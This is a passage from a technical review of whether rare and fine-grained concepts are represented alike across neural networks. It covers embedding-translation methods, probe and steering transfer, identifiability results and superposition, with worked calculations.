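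The 15.4% figure fits the rest of the evidence on vision and language models. These models agree on broad categories and much of the order within them, but not on which few items in a large collection are most alike. At least some of this loss occurs because captions omit details and one caption can fit many images, so better training alone would not remove all of it.

Two vision models retain much more agreement. Their overlap on the single nearest neighbour stays well above zero in sets of a million images, though they still disagree on many individual neighbours. Schnaus and colleagues report no comparable test of whether one vision model's images can be identified exactly in another's space.

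Being fine-grained therefore does not seem to be enough to make a distinction untranslatable between networks that receive the same kind of input. However, none of these experiments sorted its items by frequency, and agreement on words is lower for rarer words. The ImageNet test gave every class the same number of images, however rare the class was in the models' training data, so its averages could hide a few badly matched classes of rare species.

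## What learned maps between embedding spaces keep and lose

A learned map takes a vector from one network and has to predict the vector the second network would produce for the same input, while a neighbourhood score only compares the two spaces. Most learned maps score highly on ordinary text. Fewer experiments test them on specialised text or on concepts missing from the data used to fit them.

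### Learning a map without anchor pairs

vec2vec, the method of Jha and colleagues, needs only two collections of vectors, one from each text-embedding model, and the two collections can come from entirely different texts. An input adapter A₁, which is a small neural network, takes a vector x from the first model into a shared space. A second network T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ takes the result into the second model's space, so the translation is B₂(T(A₁(x))). Another pair of adapters, A₂ and B₁, handles the reverse direction.

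Without pairs, training can't compare a translation with the right answer, so it relies on indirect requirements. The adversarial loss trains extra networks, called discriminators, to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and trains the map so that they can't. The reconstruction loss penalises any change in a vector after it is mapped into the shared space and back to its own model. The cycle loss does the same for a vector translated to the other model and back. The dot-product loss penalises changes in the dot products between texts after translation. In a test on one pair of models, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the cycle loss or the dot-product loss.

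These losses do little to constrain how a map translates rare concepts. All of them are averages over the training texts, so mistranslating a concept found in one text in 100,000 barely raises them. A map can also confuse some similar concepts without raising any of the losses. For example, if two diseases are equally common and equally similar to everything else, the map could swap them and then swap them back on the return trip.

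### From Wikipedia to medical records

Jha and colleagues trained each map on a million passages per model from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. To test a map, they translated a text's vector and ranked 8,192 vectors in the target space by their closeness to the translation. In translations from IBM's Granite model to Google's GTR, the correct vector ranked first 99% of the time, and its mean cosine similarity to the translation was 0.80. Training is unstable, so they kept the best of several runs. With a fixed amount of training, only 3 of 15 runs on one pair of unrelated models reached 80% accuracy.

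They then applied the same maps to tweets and to hospital records. Averaged over the 14 translations between models built on different base networks, the results were:

| Test texts | Candidates | Mean cosine similarity | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 0.81 | 95% |
| Tweets | 800 | 0.78 | 92% |
| Hospital records | 8,192 | 0.76 | 21% |

Accuracy on the hospital records ranged from 1% to 60%, while the cosine similarity hardly changed. The records contain many terms that rarely appear in the training passages, and they resemble each other more than random Wikipedia passages do. The drop in accuracy could come from losing rare concepts, losing fine distinctions, or both.

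The map itself causes much of the loss. GTE and E5 are two of the BERT-based models whose coordinates already partly agree. The untranslated GTE vector identified the right hospital record 98% of the time, compared with 54% after translation by vec2vec. Both models clearly encode what distinguishes these records, in nearly corresponding ways, but the map obscured it. This comparison isn't possible for models with different base networks, because their untranslated coordinates don't correspond.

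Jha and colleagues also tested whether specific attributes survive translation. The records are labeled from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. The researchers embedded each description with the target model, found the ten closest to the translated record, and counted a success if at least one was correct. Across the same 14 translations, the success rate averaged 20%, compared with 9% for untranslated vectors and 76% to 100% for records and descriptions embedded by the same model. On tweets labeled with only 19 broad topics, translated vectors did about as well as the target model's own vectors.

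The translations preserved one disease, "alveolar periostitis", that never occurs in the training data, and Jha and colleagues take this as evidence of a universal representation. It shows at least that a map can carry a concept it was never trained on. But a translation counts as a success if one of ten guessed labels is correct, so common diagnoses could account for many of the successes, and the results aren't broken down by how rare the disease is.

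### Why finding the right text is an easy test

Picking one text out of 8,192 unrelated ones requires little precision. If the candidates were random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest wrong one would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with the translation, so a similarity of 0.3 with the correct vector would nearly always be enough to identify the right text. Real embeddings are less spread out, but unrelated texts still differ in many ways at once, so a map can lose most of these differences and still rank the right text first. A similarity of 0.80 leaves 36% of the correct vector's squared length (1 − 0.8²) unaccounted for, which is enough to contain many rare features.

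Cosine similarity is an even weaker test. For comparison, Jha and colleagues tried optimal transport, which matches two sets of vectors by their overall arrangement and outputs weighted averages of the candidates. On hospital records translated from Granite to GTE, it reached a mean similarity of 0.92, higher than vec2vec's 0.85, but it almost never identified the right record. All GTE vectors point in roughly the same direction, so an average of many candidates is close to all of them.

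### Linear maps and rotations

vec2vec's neural networks are not essential for this kind of accuracy. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced them with a single matrix and still used no anchor pairs. The method first groups each model's vectors into clusters and pairs up the cluster centres so that their similarities to each other agree as well as possible. Each text can then be described by its similarity to every centre, and these descriptions are comparable between models. The method pairs each text with the average of its nearest matches in the other collection, fits a rotation to the pairs, and repeats the matching and fitting with the improved map.

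This method used 60,000 texts instead of a million and ran on an ordinary processor. It ranked the right text first 96% to 100% of the time across the 12 translations tested, compared with 82% to 100% for vec2vec. A map that is close to a rotation therefore preserves most of what the retrieval test measures.

The averaging probably weakens rare concepts. If one of ten matched texts mentions a disease, the average contains only a tenth of the disease's vector. The final matrix is also a running average of successive rotations, which shrinks any direction that the rotations map differently. If two rotations send a vector in perpendicular directions, their average shrinks it to 0.71 of its original length. Directions that few texts use are the most likely to move between fits.

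The error bound that Maystre and colleagues proved for the best rotation doesn't protect rare concepts either. In the earlier example, it limited the average squared error to 0.39. If a concept occurs in a share p of the items, the average squared error on those items could be as high as 0.39/p without violating the bound. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4, so the bound rules out no error on a concept found in fewer than about one item in ten. If the dot products agreed ten times more closely, that threshold would be about one in a hundred. Maystre and colleagues give an example that reaches their bound exactly, so it can't be tightened under the same assumption.

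Anchor pairs allow more direct training. In *Embedding-Converter*, Yoon and Arık (2025) trained a four-layer network to convert a source model's vectors into the target model's vectors for the same texts. The training loss combines the error on each vector, the error in distances between random texts, and the error in distances between each text and its 100 nearest neighbours. The last term is meant to preserve fine structure, which the other two might not.

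They tested the converter by searching document collections. The score below (nDCG@10) is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results, and a perfect score is 1. The forums, most of them technical, were not in the training data.

| Conversion | Test collections | Source model | Converted vectors | Target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer Google model | 13 used in training | 0.507 | 0.536 | 0.561 |
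| Older to newer Google model | 12 new forums | 0.427 | 0.454 | 0.481 |
| OpenAI to Google model | 13 used in training | 0.521 | 0.531 | 0.561 |
| OpenAI to Google model | 12 new forums | 0.425 | 0.441 | 0.481 |

Converting between the Google models closed about half of the gap to the target model on both familiar and new collections. For the OpenAI model, it closed about a quarter on both. This is encouraging because posts in a forum about the typesetting program TeX are specialised and similar to each other. But some of the gain may come from the queries, which the target model encoded whenever the documents were converted. The training texts also covered science, finance and medicine, so the forums were closer to the training data than hospital records were for a map trained only on Natural Questions.

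### How few examples shrink a feature

The effect of rarity on a linear map can be calculated exactly in a simple case. Suppose a feature's direction is the unit vector w in the first network and the unit vector u in the second. The feature is present at strength 1 in a share p of the n anchor pairs, independently of all other features, and no other feature has a component along either direction. Ridge regression then maps w to g·u, where the gain g is the fraction of the feature's strength that the map preserves.

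The np anchors with the feature contribute np(1 − g)² to the squared error, and the penalty on large entries adds λg², where λ is its strength. The total is smallest when

g = np / (np + λ).

With 100,000 anchor pairs and λ = 10, this gives:

| Frequency p | Expected anchors with the feature | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.09 |

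When the gain g is below 0.5, a translated text can be matched to the wrong one of two nearly identical texts. If two texts differ only in that one mentions the feature, their vectors in the target space are a distance of 1 apart. The translation of the text with the feature lands 1 − g from its own counterpart and g from the other's, so if g is below 0.5, the nearest candidate is the text without the feature. In this simple case, a concept needs more than λ examples among the anchors to pass the fine test. If it has fewer, the result will look as though the second network had never learned the concept.

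Lowering λ raises the gain but also the noise. With a single example and no penalty, the fit would treat everything unusual about that one text as part of the feature. A rotation doesn't shrink any direction, but noise largely determines where it sends directions that hardly appear among the anchors.

Chaining maps increases the loss because their gains multiply. After three maps, a feature with a gain of 0.99 per map keeps 97% of its strength, while one with a gain of 0.5 keeps 12.5%. In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation*, Yang and Cao derived a general error bound showing how errors grow when maps are chained, when a collection mixes vectors from several models, and when inputs come from outside the training distribution. In their experiments with ten embedding models, mixing and chaining lowered the share of relevant documents found in the first 100 results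 by 7.2% to 92.3% for existing methods. Their own method, which combines several maps that each specialise in part of the space, lowered it by 0.5% to 2.6%. Existing maps can therefore fail badly outside their training conditions, but much of that failure can be avoided without changing the embedding models.

### How a map can carry a concept it has never seen

The gain formula assumes that each feature has a direction to itself, but in superposition a rare feature's direction is a combination of directions that common features already use.

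Ridge regression shrinks a direction less when the anchors vary more along it, whatever causes the variation. If the two networks differ only by a rotation, the gain along a principal component with variance v is nv/(nv + λ). With the numbers above, a direction where common features produce a variance of 0.01 has a gain of 0.99. The map therefore preserves a rare feature in that direction almost completely, even if no anchor contains it.

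A linear map translates a rare concept correctly only if the second network builds it from the corresponding directions in the same proportions. Suppose the first network has perpendicular directions d for dentistry and i for inflammation, and encodes alveolar periostitis as 0.6d + 0.8i. A map fitted on texts that never mention the disease sends d and i to their counterparts d′ and i′, so it sends the disease to 0.6d′ + 0.8i′. The translation is perfect if the second network also encodes the disease there. But if it encodes the disease at 0.8d′ − 0.6i′, the cosine similarity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the translation fails completely.

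The first outcome is likely if networks build rare concepts from common ones in the same way. The second is likely if training puts each rare concept wherever there is room left, because nothing would then make two networks put it in the same place.

A researcher can test this by fitting the map without any anchor texts that mention a chosen concept, and preferably without any that mention closely related concepts. The researcher then uses many examples of the concept to find its direction in each network separately, translates the first network's direction with the map, and compares the result with the second network's own direction.

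The result can then be compared with two other scores. A map fitted on shuffled pairs gives the score expected by chance, and comparing two estimates of the second network's direction, made from separate examples, gives the highest score that noise allows. To measure the effect of rarity, the researcher would repeat the test for concepts that appear with different frequencies in the networks' training data, using the same number of examples to find each direction. Several published experiments do part of this, but none seems to do all of it.

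### Words left out of the fit

The closest match is an experiment in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026). For each word, they computed the direction at a chosen layer that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many contexts. They fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them. Across 56 translations between models from different families, adding the translated direction at the middle layers made the intended word the receiving model's top choice among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time. Adding the receiving model's own direction did so 98.2% of the time.

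A subtler test is whether pushing a model towards one word also has the right effect on other words. Pushing it towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow correlated the changes in 2,499 other words under the translated direction with the changes under the model's own direction. The rank correlation was 0.78 at the middle layers, compared with 0.85 for ridge regression and about zero for a rotation fitted on shuffled pairs. The translated direction reliably produces the right word but only approximately reproduces its relations to other words.

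Most of the gap between the rotation and ridge regression came from differences in scale. Equalizing the variance along each model's own axes before rotating, then restoring the second model's variances, raised the correlation to 0.84. For these words, the two models' embeddings have much the same arrangement but are stretched differently.

The words are not rare enough to settle the question. They all come from the 40,000 most frequent English words, and each is a single token in five model families. By the 0.1/r rule for word frequency, even the rarest would occur millions of times in a training set of a few trillion tokens. Murphy and Brostow chose test words without regard to meaning, so the words used to fit the map could include close relatives of a test word. They report averages over all the words instead of results by frequency.

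In a second experiment, Murphy and Brostow compared language models with image classifiers that had never processed text. They fitted the rotation on just under 600 class names, leaving out 120 test classes and, this time, their neighbours in WordNet, a database of word meanings. Adding a translated direction to the classifier raised the intended class's score in every pairing of models, but by only 23% as much as the classifier's own direction did. Scores for sibling classes rose about two thirds as much as the intended class's score. The intended class came out ahead of all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. Broad category information therefore transferred much better than the distinction between siblings. The small number of fitting classes and the change from text to images could both contribute to this, so the result is weaker evidence about two networks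 trained on similar data.

### Behaviours, probes and steering directions

Other experiments leave a whole kind of concept out of the data used to fit the map. Murphy and Brostow extracted directions for seven personality traits from chatbots' replies and translated them with a rotation fitted on isolated words, excluding words for the traits themselves. On average, the translated directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map on even narrower data, using only the vectors two models use to score possible next tokens. In most cases, directions translated from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters changed the behaviour of the 8-billion-parameter model in much the same way as its own directions did.

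How much of a concept survives also depends on whether it is used to detect or to steer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted ridge maps between three language models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, without using any of the texts or labels that defined their test concepts. They transferred probes, which are directions used to detect a concept, and steering directions, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. For truthfulness and sentiment, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's accuracy above chance. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases.

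The transferred probes look slightly better than they are, because the target probes were nearly perfect, which left little room for scores to differ. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, still usually more than the steering directions. The maps fitted the concept texts poorly, explaining 13% to 47% of their variance, compared with 48% to 70% for neutral text. A map can therefore miss more than half of the variance in a set of texts and still preserve the distinction being tested. But truthfulness and sentiment are broad, common concepts, and the neutral texts surely contain many unlabelled examples of both.

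Translating steering directions through a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features may make them more effective. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a direction translated through the feature activations affected the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model more than one translated directly from the smaller model's vectors.

### Signs that transfer depends on frequency

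Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, come closest to testing whether a concept's frequency affects how well it transfers. They used general internet text to fit linear maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. In one experiment, they took the direction that makes Gemma 2 answer in a given European language and translated it between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions. For some languages the translated direction worked about as well as the model's own, and for others it hardly worked at all, with few cases in between. More common languages tended to transfer better.

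Uneven shrinkage could explain the failures, but uniform shrinkage can't, because Chen and colleagues rescaled each direction after translating it. Suppose a direction consists of two equal parts, one that means "not English" and is shared by all the other languages, and one that is specific to the target language. If translation multiplies the first part by 0.99 and the second by 0.09, the rescaled result still has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the correct direction, yet it contains almost no information about which language to use.

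The map's training text probably contained little of the less common languages, which could explain the result. The result is equally consistent with the two models encoding those languages differently, or with the smaller one having learned them noisily. Refitting the map with more text in the languages that failed would help distinguish these explanations. If steering then worked, both models must already have had usable directions for those languages.

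Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic dictionary features transferred between two sizes of GPT-2. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. They classed features active in every version as structural, such as one for the last comma in a list, and the rest as semantic, such as one for food. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

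Part of that failure may be unavoidable with a linear map from a smaller model. GPT-2 small represents each token with 768 numbers and GPT-2 medium with 1,024, so the translated directions can span at most 768 of the larger model's 1,024 dimensions. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings. If so, a linear map from the small model would miss many of these meanings, no matter how many anchor pairs were used to fit it. The small model may also never have learned some of them.

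## Specific to each network, or shared but hard to align

Language directions may fail to transfer because the models don't share them or because the map fails to align them, and many of the results on words, neurons and dictionaries are ambiguous in the same way. Each explanation depends on several steps, some weaker than others.

### The argument for private codes

The case that rare concepts are specific to each network goes like this:

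1. A rare concept barely lowers the training loss, which is an average over all the training data.
2. Training therefore does little to settle how a network encodes the concept.
3. The random starting values and the order of the training data settle it instead.
4. These differ between networks, so there is no common code to find.

Step 1 fails for some rare concepts, because a concept's effect on the average loss depends on how much it helps when it occurs as well as how often it occurs. Suppose a concept is present on 1 token in 100,000 and improves the prediction there by 5 nats (a unit of prediction error based on natural logarithms). It lowers the average loss as much as a concept that is present on 1 token in 100 and improves each prediction by 0.005 nats. The argument is strongest for concepts that are both rare and of little use for prediction.

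There is good evidence that chance affects what models learn about rare things more than what they learn about common ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five copies of each of five Pythia models, trained with different random seeds and ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the copies' predictions, which is zero when two models give every possible next token the same probability. The copies became more alike while they learned how common each token is, then quickly less alike as they began to use context, and then slowly more alike again. By the end of training, their predictions were close together where the next token was frequent, but further apart than before training where it was infrequent.

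Untrained models all give nearly equal probability to every token, which makes that comparison with the start of training less striking. The copies also kept getting better at predicting rare tokens while they drifted apart. But when two copies make different predictions, at least one must be wrong, so the result shows errors that depend on the random seed. To support the argument for private codes, we would need networks that make the same predictions but still encode things differently.

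### Nearly equal predictions, unrelated representations

Identifiability theory studies when a model's outputs determine its internal representations. In language models and many classifiers, the last layer computes the probability of output y for input x as

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the representation of the input, g(y) is a learned vector for each output, and the sum runs over all outputs y′. Suppose two such models have the same number of dimensions, use all of them, and give exactly the same probabilities for every input. A known theorem then guarantees that an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. Such a map would translate every concept in that layer, however rare.

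Real models never match exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence without any linear map relating their representations.

The proof starts with a model in which all the output vectors have the same length and each input lies closest to the vector of one output. A second model shuffles the positions of the outputs and moves each cluster of inputs along with its output. Each input keeps the same top prediction, but the runners-up change. As the output vectors get longer, the top prediction takes nearly all the probability, so the disagreement about the runners-up adds little to the divergence between the two models' predictions. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 cut this divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation,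 which is 1 when two representations are linearly related, never rose above 0.001.

Two models can therefore both get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have unrelated representations, at least when each training input has a single correct answer.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. The closest experiment used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. Two dimensions leave little room for a class to lie close to several others, so larger networks may not have this problem. The two models' predictions weren't very close either, with a divergence of about 1.1.

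It is also an odd example of losing rare or fine-grained concepts, because the ten classes are equally common, and cars and trucks, which are among the most alike, stayed neighbours in every run. The runs differed in which dissimilar class lay on the other side.

### A rare word in two models

A small example shows how a rare word could get a private code. Suppose two language models agree about everything except the word "chiffchaff". One dimension of their representations is +1 in passages about gardens and −1 in passages about motorways. Model A's output vector for "chiffchaff" has the value 2.3 along this dimension, and model B's has −2.3. The gap between the two settings is then 4.6 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of 100:

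| Passage | Probability of "chiffchaff" in A | Probability of "chiffchaff" in B |
|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Motorway | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

If A's predictions are correct, B's loss is higher by about 0.00036 nats per prediction in the garden passages and 0.00009 in the motorway passages. These differences are too small to notice in a model whose average loss is around 2 nats. If "chiffchaff" were a common word with a probability of 0.3 in the garden passages, the same hundredfold error in its odds would raise B's loss there by about 1 nat, nearly 3,000 times as much.

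A linear map fitted on the other words would leave every vector unchanged, because the two models represent those words the same way. So it would put A's "chiffchaff" on the wrong side of B's garden dimension, and a researcher might conclude that each model represents the bird in its own way.

But a tiny increase in loss per prediction adds up over the training data. Over 100,000 predictions in garden passages, A's probabilities imply about ten occurrences of "chiffchaff", and B's imply 0.1. If A is right, the data favour it by about 36 nats, or odds of more than 10¹⁵ to 1. With only 1,000 predictions, the data favour A by 0.36 nats, or odds of 1.4 to 1, which is almost no evidence. How well the data determine a rare word's probability therefore depends on the number of examples, not on the word's share of the data. Step 2 of the argument follows only if the examples are few in absolute terms,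 or if training ends before the network has learned from them.

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, worked out how close two models' predictions must be to rule out such cases. They compare logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. If neither model ever gives an output a probability below τ, then

squared logit distance ≤ 4(ln τ)²/τ × KL divergence.

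When the logits are close enough, the representations must be close to linearly related. But rare outputs make this guarantee weak. If τ is one in a million, the bound multiplies the divergence by about 760 million, so the divergence would have to be near 10⁻⁹ to guarantee a squared logit distance below 1.

The follow-up also includes an experiment on trained networks, in which a "teacher" learned to recognise 33 kinds of bird, along with attributes such as crest colour, from a representation of ten numbers. "Students" then learned to imitate only its outputs for the kind of bird. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities recognised the birds slightly better than the teacher did (93% against 91%), but a linear readout of the attributes was right only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teacher and 3% for guessing. For students that matched the logits, the readout was right 72–75%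 of the time. Much of the information about the attributes was evidently in the relative scores of birds to which the teacher gave very low probabilities.

This result supports step 2 less strongly than it first appears to. Matching the probabilities did little to preserve the attributes, but the students that matched the logits ended up closer to the teacher's probabilities than the students trained to match those probabilities. Training on the probabilities therefore failed to find a solution that matched them better and also kept the attributes. The attributes weren't rare, and the students that failed seem to lack them altogether, at least in a form that a linear readout can use, which is a different failure from encoding them in a private way.

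### Why networks learn broad distinctions first

Training can also end before a network has learned a fine distinction. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations for a simple case, a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear operations, trained to list the properties of items. They used a singular value decomposition to split the training data into separate distinctions, each with a strength s. Starting from a very small initial strength ε, the network learns a distinction in a time of about

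(T/s) · ln(s/ε),

where T depends on the learning rate. Stronger distinctions therefore come first.

Broad distinctions are stronger because they involve more items and properties. For example, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose all grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). The distinction between animals and plants is √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as the one between the canary and the salmon. The network separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. It learns each distinction rather suddenly, after a long period with almost no progress.

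Rarity slows learning in the same way. If the canary and the salmon both appeared 100 times less often, the strength of the difference between them would be 100 times smaller, and learning it would take roughly 100 times as long. Two rare species of one genus are hard to learn to tell apart because they are both rare and similar.

This theory explains why networks learn rare and fine distinctions last, but it doesn't support the idea of private codes. When Saxe and colleagues start the network from small random weights, every run reaches the same internal geometry, apart from an arbitrary rotation. A network that stops early hasn't learned the fine distinction yet. Two runs that stop in the middle of a sudden rise could have it at different strengths, but a linear map can correct for that. The theory leaves out superposition, where private codes seem most likely, because a purely linear network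 cannot recover more independent features than it has dimensions.

### Mixed features and failed matches

Much of the apparent evidence for private codes consists of neurons or features with no match in another network. The main objection is that matching can miss features that two networks share but mix differently. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, give a simple case in which one network has a neuron for each feature, while a neuron in the other mixes three features equally. The correlation between the mixed neuron and any of the three single-feature neurons is then 1/√3, or about 0.58. With n features per neuron, it is 1/√n.

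A linear map can undo such mixing if there are enough neurons. Suppose the features are a, b and c, and the second network's neurons compute

N₁ = (a + b + c)/√3, N₂ = (a − b)/√2, N₃ = (a + b − 2c)/√6.

No single neuron matches feature a very well, but N₁/√3 + N₂/√2 + N₃/√6 equals a exactly. Poor one-to-one matches therefore don't prove that each network has its own code. Differences in dictionary features from run to run don't prove it either if the features lie in much the same subspace.

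Longon and colleagues also trained pairs of toy networks, which differed only in their random seed, to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Even for features that both networks stored, nearly all neurons had a best match below 0.5. Sparse autoencoders greatly raised the matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, but lowered it for those with 8. The researchers suspect this is because the two 8-neuron networks had stored few of the same features.

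Superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions, limits this objection. A linear map between two 1,000-dimensional spaces is fully determined by where it sends 1,000 linearly independent features. If the networks store 10,000 features, a map that places those 1,000 correctly will also place the other 9,000 correctly only if each is the same linear combination of the first 1,000 in both networks.

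*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far similarity scores fall when two networks store the same n features in m dimensions, each in its own random arrangement. When n is much larger than m, CKA and RSA scores are only about m/n, and a linear map between the networks does similarly badly. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two networks that encode exactly the same features score about 0.09. They can even score lower than two networks that share only some of their features but have more dimensions to store them in.

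The features are still recoverable if few are active at once. If 20 of 10,000 features are active, the number of dimensions needed is a modest multiple of about 124, the value of 20·ln(10,000/20). Liu and colleagues trained networks that stored features in a recoverable way. A linear map between the raw vectors did poorly, but agreement was nearly perfect once they had decoded the features of one network. Dictionary features also aligned better than the raw vectors in pretrained vision and language models.

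Liu and colleagues point out that random arrangements are the worst case, and networks trained in similar ways may arrange their features more similarly. Their calculation also treats all features as equally strong. If a few common features carry most of the variance, they can raise the overall score while rare features remain misaligned.

Networks may differ in which features they encode, or only in how they arrange them. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the networks share the same features but each has its own arrangement. A linear map fails there, but a researcher could still translate by decoding one network's features and rebuilding them in the other. In practice that requires dictionaries, which are least reliable for rare features.

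### The argument that the tail would align with scale

The opposing argument has three steps:

1. Agreement between networks rises gradually with a concept's frequency, the amount of training data and the capacity of the networks.
2. There is no boundary below which concepts behave differently.
3. With enough data and capacity, the rare concepts would therefore align as well.

Several small experiments support step 1. As Longon and colleagues gave their two toy networks more neurons, the networks stored more of the same features, and with 32 neurons both stored nearly all 64 features. In Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations. In the comparison of Pythia copies, copies of the larger models became more alike again late in training, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

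Limited capacity can keep networks from sharing rare features even if any network could learn any of them. Jiang and colleagues proposed a model in which each network learns features at random but is more likely to learn common ones. With their default numbers, a network learns 7 of the 20 common features of a class but only 3 of its 180 rare ones. Two networks would then share on average 35% of their common features (7/20) and less than 2% of their rare ones (3/180). If each had room for 90 rare features, they would share on average half of the rare features they learned.

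Step 2 is harder to defend, because several studies find thresholds. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. For each relation, they looked for a single linear function that maps the model's vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") to its vector for the answer ("trumpet"). They scored the function by how often an edit based on it changed the model's answer to the intended one. The score correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. It was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B.

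These thresholds held regardless of how far training had progressed, so the number of examples was what mattered. The larger models needed fewer examples than OLMo-1B, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds also depend partly on the researchers' choice of 0.9 as the cutoff.

In the study, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but the linear function scored only 44%. The stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. A model can evidently learn rare facts without a single linear rule that covers them all, and two models that both know these facts might store them differently.

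The theory of Saxe and colleagues has a sharp threshold too. Suppose a category consists of Kₒ items that tend to share K_f features, in a dataset of Nₒ items and N_f features. The network learns the category only if

C = S · KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

is above 1, where S measures how much more often the features occur inside the category than outside it. With S = 1, 1,000 items and 1,600 features, a category of 40 items and 40 features has C = 1.26, and the network learns it. One of 30 items and 30 features has C = 0.71, and the network doesn't learn it at all. But if the researcher doubles the number of items, both in the category and overall, C rises by a factor of √2 to just over 1.

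Sparse autoencoders have a similar cutoff. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for individual elements, cities, animals and foods. An autoencoder was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the number of features in use. With about 12 million features in use, that threshold is roughly 1 in 12 million.

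So thresholds exist, but they move as data, models or dictionaries grow. The argument does not need step 2 as long as the threshold eventually moves past each concept.

A more serious objection is that the conclusion extrapolates from concepts that are not very rare to very rare ones. The trend could level off before reaching the very rare ones, as it would in the "chiffchaff" example if the network ran out of capacity before it had used the evidence.

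More training data also brings in new rare concepts. Suppose frequency falls as 1/rank and a network needs 1,000 examples of a concept to encode it the way other networks do. The number of concepts with at least 1,000 examples is then 1/1,000 of the number with at least one, so 99.9% of the concepts in the data are below the threshold. Ten times as much data gives ten times as many concepts both above and below the threshold, so this share stays the same. If frequency falls as 1/rank², the share is about 97%, and more data doesn't shrink it either.

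Something similar happens with dictionaries, as the seed comparison of Peng and colleagues shows once the unmatched features are counted too:

| Dictionary size | Features with a match | Features without a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 42 | 92% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 532 | 87% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 14,912 | 54% |

The numbers of matched and unmatched features both grow with scale, but the number of unmatched features grows faster. There is therefore reason to be optimistic that scale will help a particular rare concept align, but much less reason to expect it to raise the fraction of all concepts that align.

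### Concepts that both networks learned noisily

A third possibility is that both networks have learned a concept noisily, as in the square-root law for words. This looks much like a private code, because adding anchor pairs doesn't remove the disagreement in either case.

But noise should also make the concept harder to use within each network, while a private code should not. The Pythia copies made different predictions when the next token was rare, so inaccurate learning was at least part of the problem there. For the star constellations, a private code seems more likely, since the answers were mostly right.

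Averaging aligned retrained copies of a network reduces noise and also helps distinguish concepts specific to each network from those that are shared but hard to align. If each copy represents the concept in its own random direction, the average of four copies is only about half as long as a single vector, and two such averages agree no better than two single copies. If all copies of one architecture share a code specific to that architecture, averaging would preserve it, but it would still disagree with the other architecture's code.

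Copies trained on the same text can also learn the same mistake. If a surname appears in only a dozen documents, all about one court case, every copy may associate the name with that case. The copies then match well, but their shared vector poorly reflects how people use the name elsewhere, and averaging them does not correct the vector. Only copies trained on different samples of text would reveal the error. The Pythia models all learned from the same collection, so their disagreement probably understates how unreliable rare tokens are.

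### Changing a concept's frequency on purpose

Nearly all of this evidence comes from comparing rare concepts with common ones, which also differ in ways other than frequency. An experiment could isolate the effect of frequency by training networks on datasets that differ only in how often one concept appears.

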